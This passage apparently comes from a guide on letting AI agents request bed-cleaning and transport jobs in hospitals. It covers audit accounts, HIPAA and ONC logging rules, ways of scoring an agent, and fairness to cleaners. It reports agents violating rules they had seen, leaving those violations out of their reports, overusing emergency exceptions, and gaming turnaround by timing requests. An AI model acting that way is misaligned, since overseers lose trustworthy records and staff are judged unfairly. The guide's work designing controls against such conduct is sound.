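Agents had nearly always seen the document rules they violated, and their final reports often left the violations out. When agents were instructed to keep going, violation rates for document rules ranged from 1% to 90% depending on the model, so a hospital can't assume that its own agent will match the average. The hospital should put important rules in the agent's instructions. Withholding the permission is safer still, because the dispatch software will then refuse the entry whatever the agent decides.

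| Limit | Benefit | Operational cost | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate account for the agent | Auditors can tell the agent's entries from a nurse's | IT has to secure and review another account | Entries a nurse makes because the agent prompted her |
| An origin label that survives into reports | Analysts can compare jobs opened by the agent, by staff and by fixed rules | Changes to interfaces, extracts and dashboards | False or late requests with a correct label |
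| A first request time that nobody can overwrite | Later edits can't hide part of the wait | Honest mistakes stay in the record, so staff need somewhere to correct them | A first request that is already late |
| Links between cancelled and reissued jobs | The full wait stays visible | Someone has to separate real cancellations from resets | Beds for which the agent never requests cleaning |
| No right to mark scan-in or completion | Those fields stay independent of the agent | Supervisors have to fill in entries that cleaners forget | Early or mistaken entries by cleaners |

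The agent's account should also record which software version made each request. Li and colleagues found that newer models weren't reliably safer, with violation rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.1 and 21.2% for GPT-5.5. If a vendor changes the model mid-month, an auditor needs to be able to separate the jobs requested before the change from those requested after it.

The dispatch system should set the origin label from the account that made the first entry, so that the agent can't choose its own label. If the agent changes a bed to Dirty and a fixed rule then opens the job, the label should still be "agent". A separate label for staff requests that followed a prompt would be useful, but the system would need access to the log of prompts.

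Protecting the first request time stops an agent from improving its turnaround score by editing that time, but gives it more to gain from sending the first request late. The hospital therefore also needs a score that counts the delay before the request.

Linked jobs need a rule for discharges that don't happen as planned. Suppose the agent requests cleaning at 14:00 on Monday, but the patient stays until 11:00 on Tuesday. Counting turnaround from Monday's request would include 21 hours when the patient was still in the bed. The count should restart only if someone other than the agent records that the patient stayed, and the history should keep both jobs.

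The ban on the agent marking jobs complete has to cover other ways of getting the same result, such as changing the bed's status to Available. The agent can still tell a supervisor that a cleaner's badge left the room 20 minutes ago and suggest closing the job, which is still open. But a supervisor who approves 50 of these suggestions a day may stop checking them, and the completion times recorded under the supervisor's name would then be the agent's guesses.

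Emergency options also need care because, in the sample of violations that Lee and colleagues examined, agents most often broke the rule by using an exception meant for special circumstances. If the agent can mark any bed urgent, the hospital could require a person to approve each urgent request, though this might cause delays at night.

To check the limits, IT staff can log in to a test copy of the dispatch system with the agent's permissions and try each forbidden entry. The system should refuse each entry and log the attempt. The test is worth repeating after every update.

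### Current rules on accounts and logs

In the United States, the main legal requirements come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* gives the text in force in July 2026. Hospitals must allow only people and software programs with access rights to use systems that contain electronic patient health information. They must also assign each user a unique name or number for tracking identity, record and examine activity in those systems, and protect the information from improper alteration.

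The section doesn't specify how to treat an AI agent as a user, but an agent that shares a nurse's login makes it hard to track what each of them did. These rules would normally cover a dispatch record that identifies the patient, but they might not cover one that lists only a bed and a cleaner, so the hospital should ask its privacy officer. The section also doesn't list what each log entry must contain, so a hospital could comply and still produce turnaround reports that leave out who or what opened the jobs.

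These security requirements are unlikely to change soon. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026) reports that November's new privacy rule doesn't amend them. A separate security update would require annual compliance audits, but Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027* describes it as a long-term action.

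Some hospital software must also meet certification criteria from the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed for removal the criteria for tamper-resistant logs and audit reports. The final rule of October 2026 kept all the privacy and security criteria, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). But it dropped requirements that developers provide certain information about predictive decision-support tools, so a hospital that wants such details about a flow agent should ask for them in the contract. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC also declined to adopt wording on access to health information by autonomous AI systems.

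A certified log may not cover cleaning jobs. ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance* lets a developer certify a product's log without showing that it can record actions the product doesn't perform. If a different product handles dispatch, the hospital has to check that product's log separately. It also has to check the dispatch server's clock, because ONC (2024) requires synchronised time for certified audit logs, but a separate server might not follow that standard.

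Guidance on identifying agents is at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project for NIST, the US standards agency, on how to tell agents from people and link each action to the agent that took it. They ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof but set no requirements. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the draft received over 600 formal responses.

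Another question in the draft is how to apply "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs, when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. This should be easier for a flow agent than for most agents. For cleaning, a hospital can list the necessary access in advance: reading bed information, requesting jobs and cancelling them.

### Four possible scores

Turnaround is one way to score the agent. The others need the vacancy time (V), and one of them also needs the time the next patient arrives in the bed (N). As before, R is the request time and C is the completion time.

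| Score | What the agent controls | What belongs to staff | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to completion (C − R) | When the measured time starts | Assignment by supervisors, the walk to the room and the cleaning | The agent sends requests late |
| Vacancy to completion (C − V) | The delay before the request | Everything from assignment to completion | The agent takes only the easy beds, or a cleaner marks completion early |
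| Vacancy to request (R − V) | Nearly all of it | A late discharge entry, if the agent has to wait for one | The agent requests cleaning long before patients leave |
| Vacancy to next patient (N − V) | The delay before the request, and the choice of patient if it assigns beds | Cleaning, transport and the handover between wards | The agent gives beds to whoever can arrive soonest, or staff bring patients before the room is ready |

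The scores can rank the same agents very differently. In this invented example, the patient always leaves at 14:00:

| Who requests cleaning | Request | Completion | Next patient | C − R | C − V | R − V | N − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 14:10 | 15:50 | 16:50 | 100 | 110 | 10 | 170 |
| Agent that waits for a free cleaner | 15:00 | 15:50 | 16:50 | 50 | 110 | 60 | 170 |
| Agent that gives 20 minutes' notice | 13:40 | 15:30 | 16:30 | 110 | 90 | −20 | 150 |
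| Agent that asks two hours early | 12:00 | 15:50 | 16:50 | 230 | 110 | −120 | 170 |

As in the earlier examples, the agent that waits scores better on turnaround than the one that gives useful notice. If a lower number is better, the agent that asks two hours early scores best on the time from vacancy to request, although asking that early achieves nothing and could send a cleaner to an occupied bed. The helpful agent comes first only on the two scores that run from vacancy to a later event.

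But those longer scores contain many delays that have nothing to do with the agent, which makes a small improvement hard to detect. To compare two periods, a hospital needs roughly this many beds in each:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score and δ is the improvement the hospital wants to detect, both in minutes. With this many beds, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size at the usual 5% significance level. For a 10-minute improvement and made-up standard deviations:

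| Score | Standard deviation | Beds needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy to request | 20 minutes | 64 |
| Vacancy to completion | 60 minutes | 576 |
| Vacancy to next patient | 120 minutes | 2,304 |

At 385 beds a month, collecting enough beds for the last score would take about six months in each period. The real numbers would be higher, because beds on the same busy day share delays. If only half of a 10-minute improvement in request times carries through to completion, the hospital would need four times as many beds to detect it in the time from vacancy to completion.

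Vacancy to request is probably the best measure of the agent, with early requests and missed beds counted separately so they can't lower the average. Vacancy to completion, measured for every vacated bed, shows whether better requests get beds ready sooner. Vacancy to next patient suits the hospital as a whole, but a long gap on a quiet night may only mean that nobody needed the bed. Turnaround still helps EVS plan, but it's a poor score for an agent that sets the request time.

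For transport, the nearest equivalent of V is the moment the patient is ready to leave. A hospital could score the gap between that moment and the agent's request, then check whether patients reach their appointments on time.

### Fairness to cleaners and transporters

When an agent requests cleaning also affects the figures managers use to judge staff. Suppose the agent requests cleaning at 13:30 for a patient who leaves at 14:00. The cleaner arrives at 13:40, finds the bed occupied, comes back at 14:10 and finishes at 14:50. The turnaround from request to finish is 80 minutes, but the patient was still in the bed for the first 30. The wasted trip may also delay the cleaning of another bed, and that bed's record will not show the reason.

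Late requests usually make cleaners look faster, but not if the agent sends several at once. For example, patients might leave three beds at 13:00, 13:40 and 14:20, and one cleaner might take 40 minutes per bed. If the agent requests each bed as it empties, every turnaround is 40 minutes. If it sends all three requests at 14:20, the turnarounds are 40, 80 and 120 minutes. The average doubles to 80 minutes, although the cleaner works at the same speed.

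A hospital that knows V can divide the empty time more fairly. If max means the later (or larger) of two values:

delay due to the request = max(R − V, 0)

time left to EVS = C − max(R, V)

The two parts always add up to the vacancy-to-completion time. For the 13:30 request, the first part is 0 and the second is 50 minutes, so EVS is no longer blamed for the 30 minutes before the patient left. This split doesn't correct for the wasted walk or for requests sent in batches, which managers should examine separately using delay reasons and the number of requests that arrive together.

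Cleaners don't fully control even the time left to EVS. In the Rio de Janeiro intensive care unit, *Assessment of cleaning and disinfection of Intensive Care Unit beds* found that the start of cleaning depended on bed availability on other wards, how urgently a doctor wanted the bed, and the cleaners' workload. Interruptions were mainly trips to fetch cleaning materials. Battjes and colleagues note a shortage of published cleaning times, which also makes it hard to set a fair target.

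Transporters have the same problem when an agent calls them before the patient is ready. Staff should be able to see which requests came from the agent and to contest times that its mistakes affected. Before the agent goes live, any contract that ties a contractor's pay to turnaround time needs a new definition of when that time starts. Otherwise a change in the agent's settings could raise or cut the contractor's bonus without any change in the work.

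### The case for letting agents request jobs

There is still a good case for letting agents make requests. Nurses are often busy when a patient leaves, and a bed can stand empty for hours if nobody reports it. *A Multidisciplinary Quality Improvement Initiative to Improve Hospital Throughput*, from a children's hospital, lists long room turnovers as one cause of slow admissions. The hospital's cleaners used to log in to a workstation to see which rooms to clean. A request sent to a cleaner's phone avoids that step.

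Preventing forgotten requests could matter as much as sending requests sooner. Suppose nurses request cleaning an average of 10 minutes after the patient leaves, and half of that delay carries through to the time cleaning is finished. Perfectly timed requests would save about 5 minutes per bed. If nurses also forget 1.5% of beds, and each of those stands empty for an extra five hours, catching them all would save another 4.5 minutes per bed, averaged over all beds. Both gains are small at a hospital like Kishwaukee, where rooms waited two hours for a free cleaner, but they add up over thousands of beds.

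The evidence that an AI agent would achieve this is thin. At the Beijing hospital that Wei and colleagues describe, cleaners get a notification as soon as the anaesthetist clicks "End of Anesthesia". They set off while the patient is still in the operating theatre and can enter promptly once the patient has left. This shows how an early request can work, but a fixed rule, triggered by someone in the room, sends the request rather than an agent. One agent system has a published saving of 11 minutes per bed assignment, but that figure came from synthetic data.

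A hospital should therefore compare its agent with a fixed rule as well as with nurses. A rule that opens a job whenever a nurse enters a discharge would prevent many forgotten requests, and it can't pick a convenient time to open the job. The agent's extra freedom is justified only if it catches departures that nobody entered or gives notice early enough to help.

A fairly safe way to find out is to run the agent in the background for a month. It logs when it would have requested cleaning for each bed, while nurses or the fixed rule open the real jobs. An auditor can then compare the agent's times with V and count the early requests and missed beds before the agent's errors can send a cleaner to the wrong room. This test won't show how cleaners respond to the agent's requests, so the hospital would still need a live trial on a few wards.
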